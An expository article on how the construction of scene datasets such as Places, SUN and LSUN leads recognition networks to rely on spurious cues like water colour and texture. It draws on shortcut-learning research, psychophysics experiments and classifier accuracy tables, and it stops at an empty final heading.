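# How scene datasets lead recognition networks to rely on colour, texture and other spurious cues

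## Scene recognition and what makes a cue spurious

Scene recognition is the task of naming the kind of place that a photograph shows. A program receives a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list of several hundred, such as "bedroom", "canyon" or "swimming hole". The best programs are neural networks, which learn from large collections of photographs that people have labelled. The network is given only the photographs and their labels, with no definition of a canyon, so it can come to use any regularity that helps to sort the photographs, even one that has little to do with what makes a place a canyon. If most photographs under one label happen to show green water, green water becomes evidence for that label.

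Much of the research on this problem uses Places, a collection of about 10 million labelled photographs that researchers at MIT gathered through web image searches. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018), in *Places*, drew their 434 categories from a list of words that can complete the phrase "I am in a place". They argue for recognising places as well as objects with examples such as a table, which people cook or eat at in a kitchen but use for notebooks and laptops in a classroom. Most studies use one of two subsets, Places205 and Places365, which have 205 and 365 categories.

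### From a photograph to a place name

A convolutional network receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. It passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces one number for every position, high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. The map of numbers from one filter is called a channel, or a "unit". Units in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures. Later layers take the earlier maps as input, and their units can respond to larger things, such as beds, chairs or buildings.

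The last layer turns unit activity into a score for each category. In many networks an averaging step first reduces each unit's map to a single number. The last layer multiplies these numbers by class weights and adds up the results:

score of category k = w(k,1) × a(1) + w(k,2) × a(2) + … + b(k)

Here a(1) is the average activity of unit 1, w(k,1) is the class weight that links unit 1 to category k, and b(k) is a constant. If a unit responds to water and has a large positive class weight for "swimming hole", more water in the picture raises the swimming-hole score, whereas with a negative weight it lowers the score. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The demonstration program in CSAILVision's *The Places365-CNNs for Scene Classification* (2016), the download page for MIT's trained networks, gave one test photograph a probability of 0.519 for "patio",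 0.394 for "restaurant patio", and less than 0.02 for any other label.

Training sets the filters and the class weights, starting from arbitrary values. It computes a loss on a batch of labelled photographs, shifts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label, which is near zero when the network is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong.

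The networks on MIT's page use general designs for image recognition: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16, DenseNet161 and several ResNets. The number in a network's name is its number of layers. Researchers compare the networks by top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the network's most probable label is correct, and by top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among the five most probable. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), an earlier preprint on the same collection, reported top-1 accuracy on Places365 from 53.2% for AlexNet to 55.2% for VGG16, and top-5 accuracy of 83 to 85%. Random guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of about 0.3%. The highest published top-1 accuracy as of late 2026 appears to be 65.1%, reported in *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2025) for a network that learned from video, audio, text and 3D data as well as photographs.

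Ten points in nine years is slow progress for the field, and the labels are part of the reason. Zhou and colleagues say top-1 accuracy may be ill-defined for many scenes because several names can fit one place. One of their test photographs shows people camping in a junkyard. The correct label is "junkyard", but VGG16 ranked "campsite" first, with a probability of 0.31. It is hard to call this a mistake, or to tell whether the camping gear misled the network.

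### Cues, spurious cues and shortcuts

A cue is any property of an image that helps to predict its label, such as a colour, texture or object. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training photographs but could change without altering the kind of place the photograph shows. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when the cue no longer predicts the label.

In object recognition, spurious cues are often easy to tell from proper ones, because an object has an outline and the rest of the picture lies outside it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. Grass is not part of a cow, so it is a spurious cue for "cow". A scene has no such outline, and the colours and textures that cover most of the picture may be part of its definition. Grass,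 for example, is a large part of what "field" means.

As a working test, a cue is spurious if the correct label would stay the same when only that cue changed. Most forests are green, but a forest in autumn or under snow is still a forest, so greenness is a spurious cue for "forest", while the presence of trees is not. Sand is a less clear case because the answer depends on what replaces it. A shore with black sand or pebbles is still a beach, but a strip of mown lawn beside the sea is not.

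Whether a cue is spurious also depends on how the makers of a collection define the category. ImageNet, a large collection built mainly around objects, has one category for ice-skating rinks, while Places separates indoor rinks from outdoor ones. A roof over the ice is therefore a spurious cue in ImageNet but a defining one in Places. Some categories also have vague boundaries. Zhou and colleagues found 53 pairs or groups of categories that their annotators mixed up, including "pond" and "lake", and they print a row of photographs that changes gradually from field to forest. The right label changes somewhere along that row as the number of trees changes, but no definition specifies where.

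Whether relying on a cue does harm also depends on where the network is used. Suppose that every operating room in one hospital has green walls. The colour isn't part of what makes a room an operating room, but a network used only in that hospital can rely on it with no loss of accuracy. The same network will fail in a hospital that paints its operating rooms white.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) builds this dependence on the task into its formal definition of a spurious correlation. Some input features are marked as relevant, meaning that a solver working in the intended way would use them. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, even if the two always occur together. For a network that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds, the background is spurious if the aim is to classify by the bird's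 body, but the body is spurious if the aim is to classify by habitat. People have to decide which features are relevant, and for scenes they can reasonably disagree.

Steinmann and colleagues say that a model takes a shortcut whenever it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues instead define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training pictures and on new pictures from the same source, but fails on pictures that differ systematically from the training set. Testing on such pictures is the only way to distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. A rule that works on the training pictures but fails on new ones from the same source is overfitted. In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to distinguish stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners.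 The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

The test photographs in Places365 come from the same collection as the training photographs, so relying on a spurious cue doesn't lower a network's test accuracy. A network could therefore reach a top-1 accuracy of 65% whether it uses spurious cues heavily or not at all.

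### An invented example: the colour of water

The following numbers are invented, though the cue is not far-fetched, since one unit in a real scene network responds to water that is not blue. Suppose that a collection holds 1,000 photographs of swimming holes and 1,000 of grottos, with these water colours:

| Label | Non-blue water | Blue water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
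| Grotto | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 950 photographs with non-blue water, 800 show swimming holes, a probability of 800/950, or about 0.84. Of the 1,050 with blue water, 850 show grottoes, a probability of about 0.81. A rule that uses only the colour of the water therefore labels 800 + 850 = 1,650 of the 2,000 photographs correctly, or 82.5%. The cue is spurious by the working test, because a grotto with green water is still a grotto. In a region where both kinds of place have blue water half the time, the rule's accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

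Mutual information measures how much one property reveals about another. It builds on entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits; one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a label Y and a cue C,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label before anyone looks at the cue, and H(Y | C) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of swimming holes and grottos, H(Y) is 1 bit. Among photographs with non-blue water the remaining entropy is 0.63 bits, and among those with blue water it is 0.70 bits. Weighted by how often each colour occurs, the average is 0.67 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.33 bits. A useless cue would give 0, and a cue that settled the label every time would give 1.

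The measure is calculated in the same way for every cue, including sand on beaches, so its value does not show whether a cue belongs to the definition of the place. The value for a given cue can also differ between regions. In the region where both kinds of place have blue water half the time, the mutual information between colour and label is zero.

Steinmann and colleagues call such an association world-induced or sampling-induced, depending on its source. Grotto water may really be blue more often because of how light enters sea caves, which would make the association world-induced. If grottos come in every colour but photographers mostly upload the blue ones, the association is sampling-induced. Better sampling would remove a sampling-induced association, but even a perfectly representative collection would contain a world-induced one.

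### Why training favours such rules

Mutual information measures how much a cue can reduce the training loss. A network that ignored the photographs and gave each label a probability of one half would have a cross-entropy loss of 1 bit per photograph. A network that used only water colour, and gave the probabilities 0.84 and 0.81 from the table, would have a loss of 0.67 bits. The reduction of 0.33 bits equals the mutual information. Any cue that carries information about the label can lower the loss, whether or not it is spurious. But in the region where colour and label are unrelated, the same probabilities produce a loss of about 1.40 bits, which is worse than ignoring the photograph.

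This explains why a network would use water colour, but not why it would use colour instead of the cave's rock walls and roof, which are better guides to what a grotto is. This is partly because some cues are easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that the standard training procedure, which adjusts the network in many small steps, favours simple functions, and that cross-entropy loss tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. When a network can already use one cue to assign a high probability to the correct label for most photographs, the loss on those photographs is small, so further training does little to make it learn harder cues.

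In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often confused the two. They generated artificial data with two cues, set both properties by hand, and compared trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier. The comparison matters because even the optimal classifier may make some use of the less reliable cue when the two cues are correlated. Linear models stayed close to the optimum, but networks with even a single nonlinear layer relied too much on the more available cue, and deeper networks did so more strongly. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied mainly on the more available cue even though the other was more predictive.

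In a version with pictures, each image held a circle and a square whose colours were the two cues, and the larger a shape was, the more available its cue. ResNet-18 over-relied on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less well than the smaller shape's colour. If this carries over to photographs, it is a particular problem for scenes, since water, sky, sand and foliage often fill much of the frame. But circles and squares differ greatly from photographs of grottos, and the experiment does not establish how available water colour is compared with the shape of a cave.

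The colour rule in the invented example misclassifies 350 photographs, the 200 blue swimming holes and the 150 non-blue grottos, so training can still reduce the loss. The network may learn to use the cave roof and the rock walls as well as colour. It may also memorise individual photographs that the colour rule gets wrong. Steinmann and colleagues note that networks with very many adjustable values can memorise such exceptions without learning the relevant features any better. In either case, the loss does not require the network to stop using colour.

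More data alone does not solve the problem, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, because a larger collection can contain the same systematic associations. Ten times as many photographs from the same sources would give roughly 8,000 swimming holes and 1,500 grottos with non-blue water, and the colour would still provide 0.33 bits of information.

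## How the photographs in scene datasets were chosen

If a larger collection from the same sources keeps the same associations between cues and labels, the sources and the filtering deserve a close look. Zhou and colleagues describe each stage of building Places and give counts for most stages, but they did not measure how any stage affected these associations, and apparently nobody has since. The likely effects are therefore mostly inferred from the procedure, although research on other collections supports some of them.

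### Category names and web searches

The category names come from SUN, an earlier scene collection. Its makers started with 70,000 terms from WordNet, a database of English words. They grouped synonyms and split words that cover different views, such as the inside and outside of a church, and ended with about 900 categories. Zhou and colleagues searched for each name on Google Images, Bing Images and the photo-sharing site Flickr. They paired each name with 696 common English adjectives, such as "messy", "sunny" and "desolate", to get more varied pictures. The searches found about 60 million colour images of at least 200 by 200 pixels.

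A search engine can return only what somebody photographed and put online. People probably photograph beaches more often in sunshine than in rain, and if so, blue sky is more common in search results for "beach" than on real beaches. The adjectives partly offset this, since "desolate beach" should bring up greyer pictures, but they can also add their own associations. Every category had the same list of adjectives, but the number of good results for each pair depended on what was online. "Sunny beach" presumably returns far more of them than "sunny basement".

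Photographers also choose where to point the camera. For *Places in the Wild* (Greene, 2026), a team photographed 810 locations within reach of New York City from a tripod, turning the camera 5 degrees between shots and recording many views that nobody would upload. Greene then used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text, to give each view one of 260 category names, and calculated the entropy of the names at each location. The category averages ran from 0.15 bits for fabric stores, which look like fabric stores in almost every direction, to 4.07 bits for art schools, which is as uncertain as an even choice among 17 names. Anyone who wants a photograph to show an art school has to pick the right direction, so easels are probably more common in web photographs of art schools than in the average view inside one. Some of the spread may come from CLIP's errors on unusual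 views.

The English queries probably affected which countries the photographs show. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied images of 20 common subjects, including kitchens, beaches and mountains, from three large collections of web images with English captions. They used a language model to identify each image's country from place names in its caption. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that gave a location, and South America for 1.8%. In the Spanish captions of one collection, South America's share was 26.4%.

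Places was not among these collections, and a search engine's ranking may favour different pictures from those in a general crawl of the web. Still, English queries probably did not produce an even spread of countries. The evidence is weaker for indoor scenes, because 83% of the kitchen captions in the largest English set gave no location. Many photographs from one country can also lack variety. Basu and colleagues found that Norway appeared more often than Mexico but in less varied images, mostly of mountain landscapes, scenic views and bridges. A network trained on such pictures could learn to treat the look of one country's mountains as evidence for "mountain".

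### Yes or no from paid workers

Most of the 60 million candidates did not show the place in the query. Zhou and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to sort them. Each worker sorted one category at a time, reading a definition and seeing right and wrong examples before going through 750 photographs. In the first round, the answer was "No" unless the worker pressed a key. The accepted photographs went to a second round, in which the default was "Yes", and workers rejected 25.4% of them. A trial third round changed too little to be worth continuing. The two rounds left 7,076,580 photographs in 476 categories, about one in eight of the candidates.

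This procedure probably favoured typical examples. A worker who was unsure in the first round could leave the answer at "No", and the second round could not restore a rejected photograph. The quality check may have had a similar effect. Each batch contained 60 control photographs from SUN, half of them true examples of the category, and Zhou and colleagues kept the batch only if the worker labelled at least 90% of them correctly. They describe most SUN photographs as prototypical of their class, so workers could pass by recognising typical photographs, and the check showed little about how they treated unusual ones.

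Psychological research makes the inference more plausible. *Estimating scene typicality from human ratings and image features* (Ehinger, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) starts from the idea that some scenes are more typical of their category than others, and reports how people ranked photographs by typicality. A conference abstract on indoor scenes gives its result in its title, *Untypical scene exemplars are easier to remember, but harder to categorize*. Neither study looked at the Places workers. A preference for typical photographs also need not strengthen a spurious cue. Blue water may make a picture of a grotto more typical, but so does a visible cave roof, and a filter that favours both would also give the network more examples of the proper cue.

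### Photographs proposed by a network

The web holds many more photographs of bedrooms than of caves, so the categories were unequal in size. After two rounds, 98 categories had more than 20,000 photographs, while 63 had fewer than 1,000. To fill the smaller categories, Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet on 1,000 photographs from each of the 413 categories that had enough. It reached an accuracy of 32% on held-out photographs. They ran it on the 53 million images left over from the earlier rounds, since a picture that came up in a search for living rooms might show a bedroom. For each category with too few photographs, workers checked the images that the network placed in it with a probability above 0.8. This added about 3 million photographs and raised the number of categories with more than 20,000 to 240.

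The workers could reject a wrong proposal, but they never saw the photographs that the network had ranked low. If the network had already learned a spurious cue, it would have proposed mainly photographs that contained the cue. In the invented collection, 800 of 1,000 swimming holes have non-blue water. Suppose that another 1,000 swimming holes with the same mix of colours are among the leftovers. If the network is confident about half of the 800 non-blue ones but only a tenth of the 200 blue ones, it proposes 400 non-blue photographs and 20 blue ones. The workers correctly accept them all. The category now has 1,200 photographs with non-blue water and 220 with blue water, so the non-blue share has risen from 80% to 84.5%.

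It is unknown whether this happened in Places. The threshold of 0.8 makes it more likely, because a network with 32% accuracy would reach that confidence mostly on photographs very similar to those it had trained on. But this step applied only to categories short of photographs, and it supplied less than a third of the final collection.

Unequal category sizes can also change which label a cue favours. Suppose green water appears in 60% of the photographs in one category and 30% of those in another that is three times as large. The larger category then has 90 green-water photographs for every 60 in the smaller one, so the colour alone favours the larger category even though a smaller share of its photographs show it. The training set of Places205 has between 5,000 and 15,000 photographs per category, which allows a ratio of three to one. The standard training set of Places365 has between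 3,068 and 5,000, a ratio of at most 1.6 to one, so with the same percentages green water would favour the smaller category.

### Merging and separating categories

Zhou and colleagues merged 46 pairs of categories that had nearly the same meaning, such as "ski lodge" and "ski resort", or "garbage dump" and "landfill". This probably removed some spurious cues. If two names mean the same thing, only accidents of the search results distinguish their photographs, so a network could tell them apart only by learning those accidents.

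They used a different method for the 53 pairs of categories that workers had confused. Workers had filed canyons and buttes under "mountain", for instance, and jacuzzis under "indoor swimming pool". New workers saw several typical examples of both categories and then sorted each photograph into one, the other or neither. Most people find this easier than a plain yes or no, and it is closer to what the network has to do. But workers may sort by whichever difference between the examples is easiest to see. If the sample ponds were greener than the sample lakes, some workers may have sorted by colour. The labels would then depend on colour, and a test with labels made the same way would mark a network correct for relying on colour.

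The finished collection has 10,624,928 photographs in 434 categories.

### Two related collections

SUN is much smaller than Places. It contains 131,072 images in 908 categories (Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues, *SUN Database*, 2014), or about 144 per category, compared with more than 24,000 per category in Places. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates so that the two collections would not share photographs, but both use the same category names and take their photographs from the internet. An association common on the web could therefore appear in both.

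Scene photographs also contain more possible object cues than photographs of single objects. In *Scene recognition with CNNs*, Herranz, Jiang and Li (2018) compared the objects in ImageNet with those that people had outlined in SUN397, a 397-category subset of SUN. An ImageNet picture usually contained one big object, while a SUN397 picture typically contained many small ones. Each of those small objects may appear more often with some scene labels than with others.

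Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) wanted about a million photographs per category for *LSUN*, too many for people to check one by one. They took ten scene categories from SUN and searched Google Images with the same 696 adjectives, repeating each search for every three-day period since 2009. Workers labelled a random sample of the results, and a network trained on this sample scored the rest. The program accepted images above a score at which 95% of the test images were true examples, and discarded those below a score under which only 1% of the true examples fell. Images between the two scores went through further rounds with new human labels until few enough remained for people to label them all. On average, the process needed one human label for every 40 images.

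In Places, a person had to approve every photograph that the network proposed, whereas most photographs in LSUN were added by the network without a human check. Yu and colleagues asked trained experts to check 11 of LSUN's object categories, and about 90% of the labels were correct, but they report no such check for the scenes. LSUN has one advantage with unusual photographs, because an image that the network could not classify confidently stayed in the pool and could still reach a person, while Places excluded leftover images with a probability below 0.8. But each round of LSUN also discarded about 1% of the true examples, presumably the least typical ones. Yu and colleagues also kept duplicates, so a picture that many websites copied counts several times, which gives its colours more weight in the dataset.

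More data of this kind improves test results. When Yu and colleagues trained a network on ten categories from Places and LSUN together, its error on Places photographs was 22.2%, compared with 28.6% when trained on Places alone. But the two collections used the same category names and adjectives as search terms, and had one search engine in common, so spurious cues in the training photographs may also have helped the network on the test photographs.

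### What the diversity measure can miss

Zhou and colleagues argue that high diversity can compensate for the bias of internet photographs, and they devised a way to measure it. If collection A is more diverse than collection B, two random photographs from A should look less alike than two from B. They define the diversity of A relative to B as

Div_B(A) = 1 − p( d(a1, a2) < d(b1, b2) )

where a1 and a2 are random photographs from A, b1 and b2 are random photographs from B, d is the visual difference between two photographs, and p is a probability. With three collections, the difference between the two photographs from A has to be smaller than both of the others to count against A.

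The diversity of Places, ImageNet and SUN was measured by asking people which photographs looked alike. In each trial a worker saw 12 pairs of photographs of one kind of place, four pairs from each collection, and picked the pair that looked most alike. There were 40 trials for each of the 88 categories the collections share, with two workers per trial. A collection's diversity is 1 minus the share of trials in which workers picked one of its pairs, so three equally diverse collections would each score 0.67.

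Greene later compared the same collections without human judges. Greene used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to convert 5,000 random photographs from each collection into lists of numbers, reduced each list to ten numbers, and then added up the variances of those ten numbers for each collection.

| Collection | Trials in which workers picked its pair | Relative diversity (88 categories) | Greene's variance (whole collection) |
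|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 17% | 0.83 | 53.46 |
| ImageNet | 33% | 0.67 | 46.33 |
| SUN | 50% | 0.50 | 47.04 |

Places comes first on both measures, which is some evidence that it is more varied than the other two. Greene's photographs scored 57.28. Small gaps in the last column mean little, because a higher-resolution version of Places with the same number of photographs scored only 40.62, a drop about twice as large as the gap between Places and SUN. The figure of 0.83 does not cover the 3 million photographs that AlexNet helped to find, because Zhou and colleagues took the Places photographs for this experiment from the second round of labelling for an earlier version of the collection.

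A bigger problem for the study of spurious cues is that relative diversity compares photographs only within a category, while an association between a cue and a label depends on differences between categories. Swimming-hole photographs could vary in their rocks, bathers, seasons and viewpoints but always show green water, while equally varied grotto photographs always showed blue water. Workers would seldom find two photographs in the same category alike, so both categories would score well. Yet the colour of the water would identify the label every time, providing a full bit of mutual information. If every photograph in both categories showed blue water instead, the collection would be less diverse, but the colour would carry no information about the label.

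Other researchers also treat diversity and association as separate properties of a dataset. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) cites a scheme by Mitchell and colleagues that lists them separately. *Position* (2024), which examines how dataset makers support their claims of diversity, points out that shortcuts can raise a model's accuracy without any gain in diversity.

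### Counts of objects, people and countries

The direct way to find an association is to count how often a cue appears under each label. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, did this for objects in Places365. They ran YOLO-World, a program that finds and names objects, on about 1.8 million photographs. It looked for 80 kinds of object and made about 4.6 million detections. For each object o and scene category s they calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information:

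NPMI(o, s) = log2[ P(o, s) / (P(o) × P(s)) ] / ( −log2 P(o, s) )

Here P(o, s) is the share of all photographs that are in the category and contain the object, P(o) is the share that contain the object, and P(s) is the share in the category. The formula describes a single pair of object and category, whereas ordinary mutual information averages over every combination of cue and label. It gives 1 when the object and category always occur together, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they never occur together. Suppose an object appears in 1% of all photographs but in half of those in one of 365 equally large categories. The object is then 50 times as common in that category as in the whole collection, and the formula gives about 0.59.

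Pizza scored +0.87 with "pizzeria", about 0 with "indoor pub" and −0.18 with "zen garden". It is therefore a strong cue for "pizzeria", though people could disagree about whether the cue is spurious.

The detector's mistakes also affect the counts. In the main experiment of the same paper, Zlotnikov and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from Places365, and five other detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects than in the original pictures. The detectors did best when the association was moderate and worse towards both extremes. If YOLO-World behaves similarly, its counts are least reliable for the most and the least expected pairs, which matter most here. When the researchers recalculated the associations with each of the other five detectors, the results correlated with the first set at 0.68 to 0.78, so the broad pattern does not depend on one detector.

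A fixed list of 80 objects has no entries for water, sand, trees or walls. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) instead trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break CLIP's description of an image into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. For each label, the method covers the region where a feature is active, and separately shows only that region, to measure how much CLIP's match between picture and label depends on the feature. It flags a feature as a bias if CLIP can match the picture to the label without it and the feature is unusually strong in photographs with that label. In an audit of SUN397 and two collections of other kinds of image, Choi and Lim found that "ice skating rink" was associated with New York City, and that labels had an average of 2.45 features flagged as biases.

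That average depends heavily on the cut-off, which is one standard deviation above the mean strength of the features that CLIP does not need. Most labels will have at least one feature above this cut-off. The method also relies on CLIP to determine which features are essential to a label, and CLIP may use shortcuts itself. On annotated test collections, it recognised objects well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.83, but textures less well, at 0.57.

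The most detailed counts of people and countries come from collections other than Places. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a tool that counts objects, people and places of origin, and used a network trained on Places to sort photographs into 16 broad groups of scenes. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, women appeared more often in shopping and dining scenes and men more often on sports fields. People with lighter skin appeared more often in homes and hotels, and people with darker skin more often in outdoor transport scenes. If Places has similar patterns, a network trained on it could use a person's appearance to identify the scene.

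Part of the gender pattern may come from the labels. When a person in COCO was too small or too hidden to identify, annotators still tended to write "man", and on sports fields they wrote it 2.9 times as often as "woman". The scene groups are also uncertain because a Places network assigned them, possibly using spurious cues.

Wang and colleagues also examined a collection of Flickr photographs from 196 countries. They estimated that visitors had taken most of the pictures in about 47% of those countries. Using the tool, they found no notable difference in appearance between visitors' and locals' photographs, although one would expect the two groups to photograph a country differently.

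None of these audits reports how often each colour appears under each scene label. Places365 now has a full table of its objects, but nobody seems to have checked whether its swimming holes really have green water more often than its grottos do.

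## How much colour and texture alone reveal about a scene

Researchers can measure how closely colours and scenes are linked by counting how often each colour appears under each scene label. They can also remove the colour from photographs and test whether people find the scenes harder to name, or give a program only the colour and measure how often it labels the scene correctly. They have run such experiments on both colour and texture, the fine pattern of a surface such as leaves, ripples or brick.

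### People naming scenes at a glance

Oliva and Schyns (1996), in *Color Influences Fast Scene Categorization*, showed twenty students 120 photographs, divided equally among beaches, forests, valleys, cities, roads and rooms. The researchers expected colour to be "diagnostic" of the three natural categories, meaning that it predicts them, because beaches, forests and valleys each come in few colours, while cities, roads and rooms come in many. The students saw every photograph in its normal colours, in shades of grey and in wrong colours.

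The three versions had to be equally bright so that an effect of brightness would not be mistaken for an effect of colour. Oliva and Schyns converted the photographs to L\*a\*b\*, a colour code in which one number gives a pixel's brightness and the other two place it between red and green and between yellow and blue. Swapping or inverting the last two numbers turns a yellow banana red or blue without changing its brightness. For each photograph, they kept whichever of the three possible changes a panel of judges found least typical of the scene.

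Each picture appeared for 120 milliseconds (ms), and the students said the category aloud as fast as they could. Natural scenes took 786 ms in normal colour and 816 ms in grey, while wrong colours took 46 ms longer than normal colour. Cities, roads and rooms took almost the same time in colour (738 ms) as in grey (742 ms). A second experiment cut the viewing time to 30 ms. Normal colour still made students faster at naming natural scenes but not the others, and wrong colours were no longer slower than grey.

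These times cover correct answers only, so they don't show how many scenes people get wrong without colour. The number seems to be small. In *Scene perception in posterior cortical atrophy*, which compares patients who have a degenerative brain disease with healthy people, the healthy group's error rate on natural scenes was 1.3% in colour and 1.7% in grey. With error rates this low, a real effect would be hard to detect. Goffaux, Jacques and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnostic colours contribute to the early stages of scene categorization*, did find an effect on accuracy as well as speed. People did best with the normal colours, less well in grey and worst with wrong colours.

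Colour may matter less when people have to react very quickly. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* reviews experiments in which people, and in one case monkeys, spotted a target, such as an animal, just as well in flashed grey pictures as in colour ones. Colour helped in slower tasks, where responses took more than about 400 ms, such as Oliva and Schyns's naming task.

Some patients nearly show what colour can do by itself. *Colour agnosia impairs the recognition of natural but not of non-natural scenes* describes the case in its title and cites work on another patient, D.F., who could not recognise things by their form but used colour to sort scenes. For people with normal vision, the position of the colours seems to matter too. From their experiments in *Diagnostic colors mediate scene recognition*, Oliva and Schyns (2000) concluded that people recognise a scene quickly from large, coarse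 blobs of colour, which combine with brightness to give a rough layout.

The evidence on texture is less direct. In *When is scene identification just texture recognition?*, Renninger and Malik (2004) asked people to identify scenes they had seen for less than 70 ms. A conference abstract on the same question, Walker and Malik's *When is scene recognition just texture recognition?* (2010), gives the viewing times as 37 to 69 ms. Participants always did better than chance and improved with longer viewing. Renninger and Malik proposed that a simple analysis of texture partly explains this. But a photograph shown that briefly still contains its layout and objects, so the results don't show that people relied on texture.

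A stricter test keeps only the amounts of coarse and fine pattern in each direction and scrambles where in the picture the patterns lie. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, review evidence that this makes people much worse at naming the kind of place. In one experiment, people still named a scene 15 to 18 ms faster after seeing a scrambled picture, the same gain as after an intact one, so the amounts alone carry some information. The scrambling also breaks up the small edges that make leaves look like leaves, so the test probably underestimates how much texture reveals.

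### Training a classifier on one cue

A person brings a lifetime of other knowledge to the task. A program can start with nothing but the cue, which makes a cleaner measurement possible. The researcher first describes every photograph by a set of numbers that capture only the cue, such as how many pixels have each colour. A classifier learns to predict the labels from these numbers and then labels held-out photographs from the same collection. Its accuracy lies somewhere between that of random guessing and that of a classifier that uses the full image. One way to express where is

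share = (A_cue − A_chance) / (A_full − A_chance)

where each A is an accuracy. A useless cue gives 0, and a cue that does as well as the full image gives 1. In the invented collection of swimming holes and grottos, water colour alone labels 82.5% of the photographs correctly, and chance is 50%. If a classifier with the full image reached 95%, the share would be 32.5/45, or about 0.72.

The same comparison for each category shows where the cue is useful, but one also has to count how many photographs from other categories the classifier wrongly assigns to that category. A classifier that calls every green photograph a forest will find nearly all the forests, but it will also label golf courses and rice paddies as forests.

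The method works for any cue that a researcher can express as numbers. *Statistics of high-level scene context* applies it to objects, using a linear classifier to predict the scene from how crowded the picture is, which objects it contains, and how they are arranged.

A high score means that a program could use the cue to help predict the labels in that collection. A given scene network may still not use it, because that network could also learn from the rest of the photograph, and using the cue would not necessarily be a mistake. A low score does not prove that the cue is uninformative, because the classifier or the numbers used to describe the cue may have missed some of the information it carries about the label.

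### Colour, texture and layout on 397 categories

In 2010 Xiao and colleagues, who made SUN, scored more than a dozen such descriptions separately on the 397 SUN categories with at least 100 photographs. They trained support vector machines to separate each category from all the others, using 50 photographs per category. They tested on another 50 per category and averaged the results over ten different splits.

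The colour histogram divides the L\*a\*b\* colour space into 784 boxes and counts the pixels in each. The texture histogram runs a bank of small filters over the photograph, matches each pixel's responses to the nearest of 512 standard patterns, called textons, and counts the pixels matched to each. Both histograms ignore where in the picture a pixel lies. A variant keeps separate counts for ground, upright surfaces, porous things and sky, so it retains a little of the layout. The "tiny image" is the colour photograph shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. GIST, a description of layout, ignores colour and records the strength of edges in each direction and at each scale within each cell of a 4 by 4 grid.

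In 2014 Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison and added Overfeat, a set of features from a network trained on ImageNet. They also tested two easier tasks on the same photographs, telling indoor from outdoor scenes and sorting scenes into 16 broad groups. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Even guess | Colour by region | Tiny image | GIST | Texture | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
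| Indoor or outdoor | 50 | 70.0 | 82.7 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| 16 groups | 6.3 | 17.3 | 28.6 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 60.7 |
| 397 categories | 0.25 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 16.3 | 21.6 | 42.7 |

By the formula above, texture provides 90% of the available gain on the indoor-outdoor task and 50% on the 397 categories. Colour's share falls from 45% to 9%. Its 4.2% accuracy on the 397 categories is about 17 times better than guessing, but it still means that about 96% of images are misclassified.

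How much colour reveals about a scene depends on which categories are being compared. Anderson, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Category systems for real-world scenes*, note that colour may be enough to tell natural scenes from streets, yet help much less in telling a field from a forest. They also suggest that colour helps with indoor scenes because these tend to look yellowish or brownish under artificial light. In a long list like SUN's, many categories have similar colours.

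The tiny image shows that a low score does not necessarily mean a lack of information. It contains both the colours and their positions, and it beats colour by region on the two easier tasks. It does worse on 397 categories, probably because the classifier compares images position by position, and two photographs of the same kind of place rarely line up. More training photographs would also help. Accuracy on SUN kept rising as Xiao and colleagues went from 1 to 50 training photographs per category, so a colour classifier trained on the far larger Places365 might do considerably better than 4.2%.

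Better summaries of small patches raised accuracy further. Xiao and colleagues cite 47.2% for a method based on Fisher vectors, which pool detailed statistics of patches from the whole image and, in their basic form, discard the patches' positions. This beat Overfeat's 40.3% and came close to the results of later network features. *Convolutional Network Features for Scene Recognition* reports 45.6% for features from the whole image and 50.3% with a spatial pyramid, which also describes parts of the image separately. A program can therefore score well on SUN using local patterns and little knowledge of how a place is arranged.

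### Where the machine beats people

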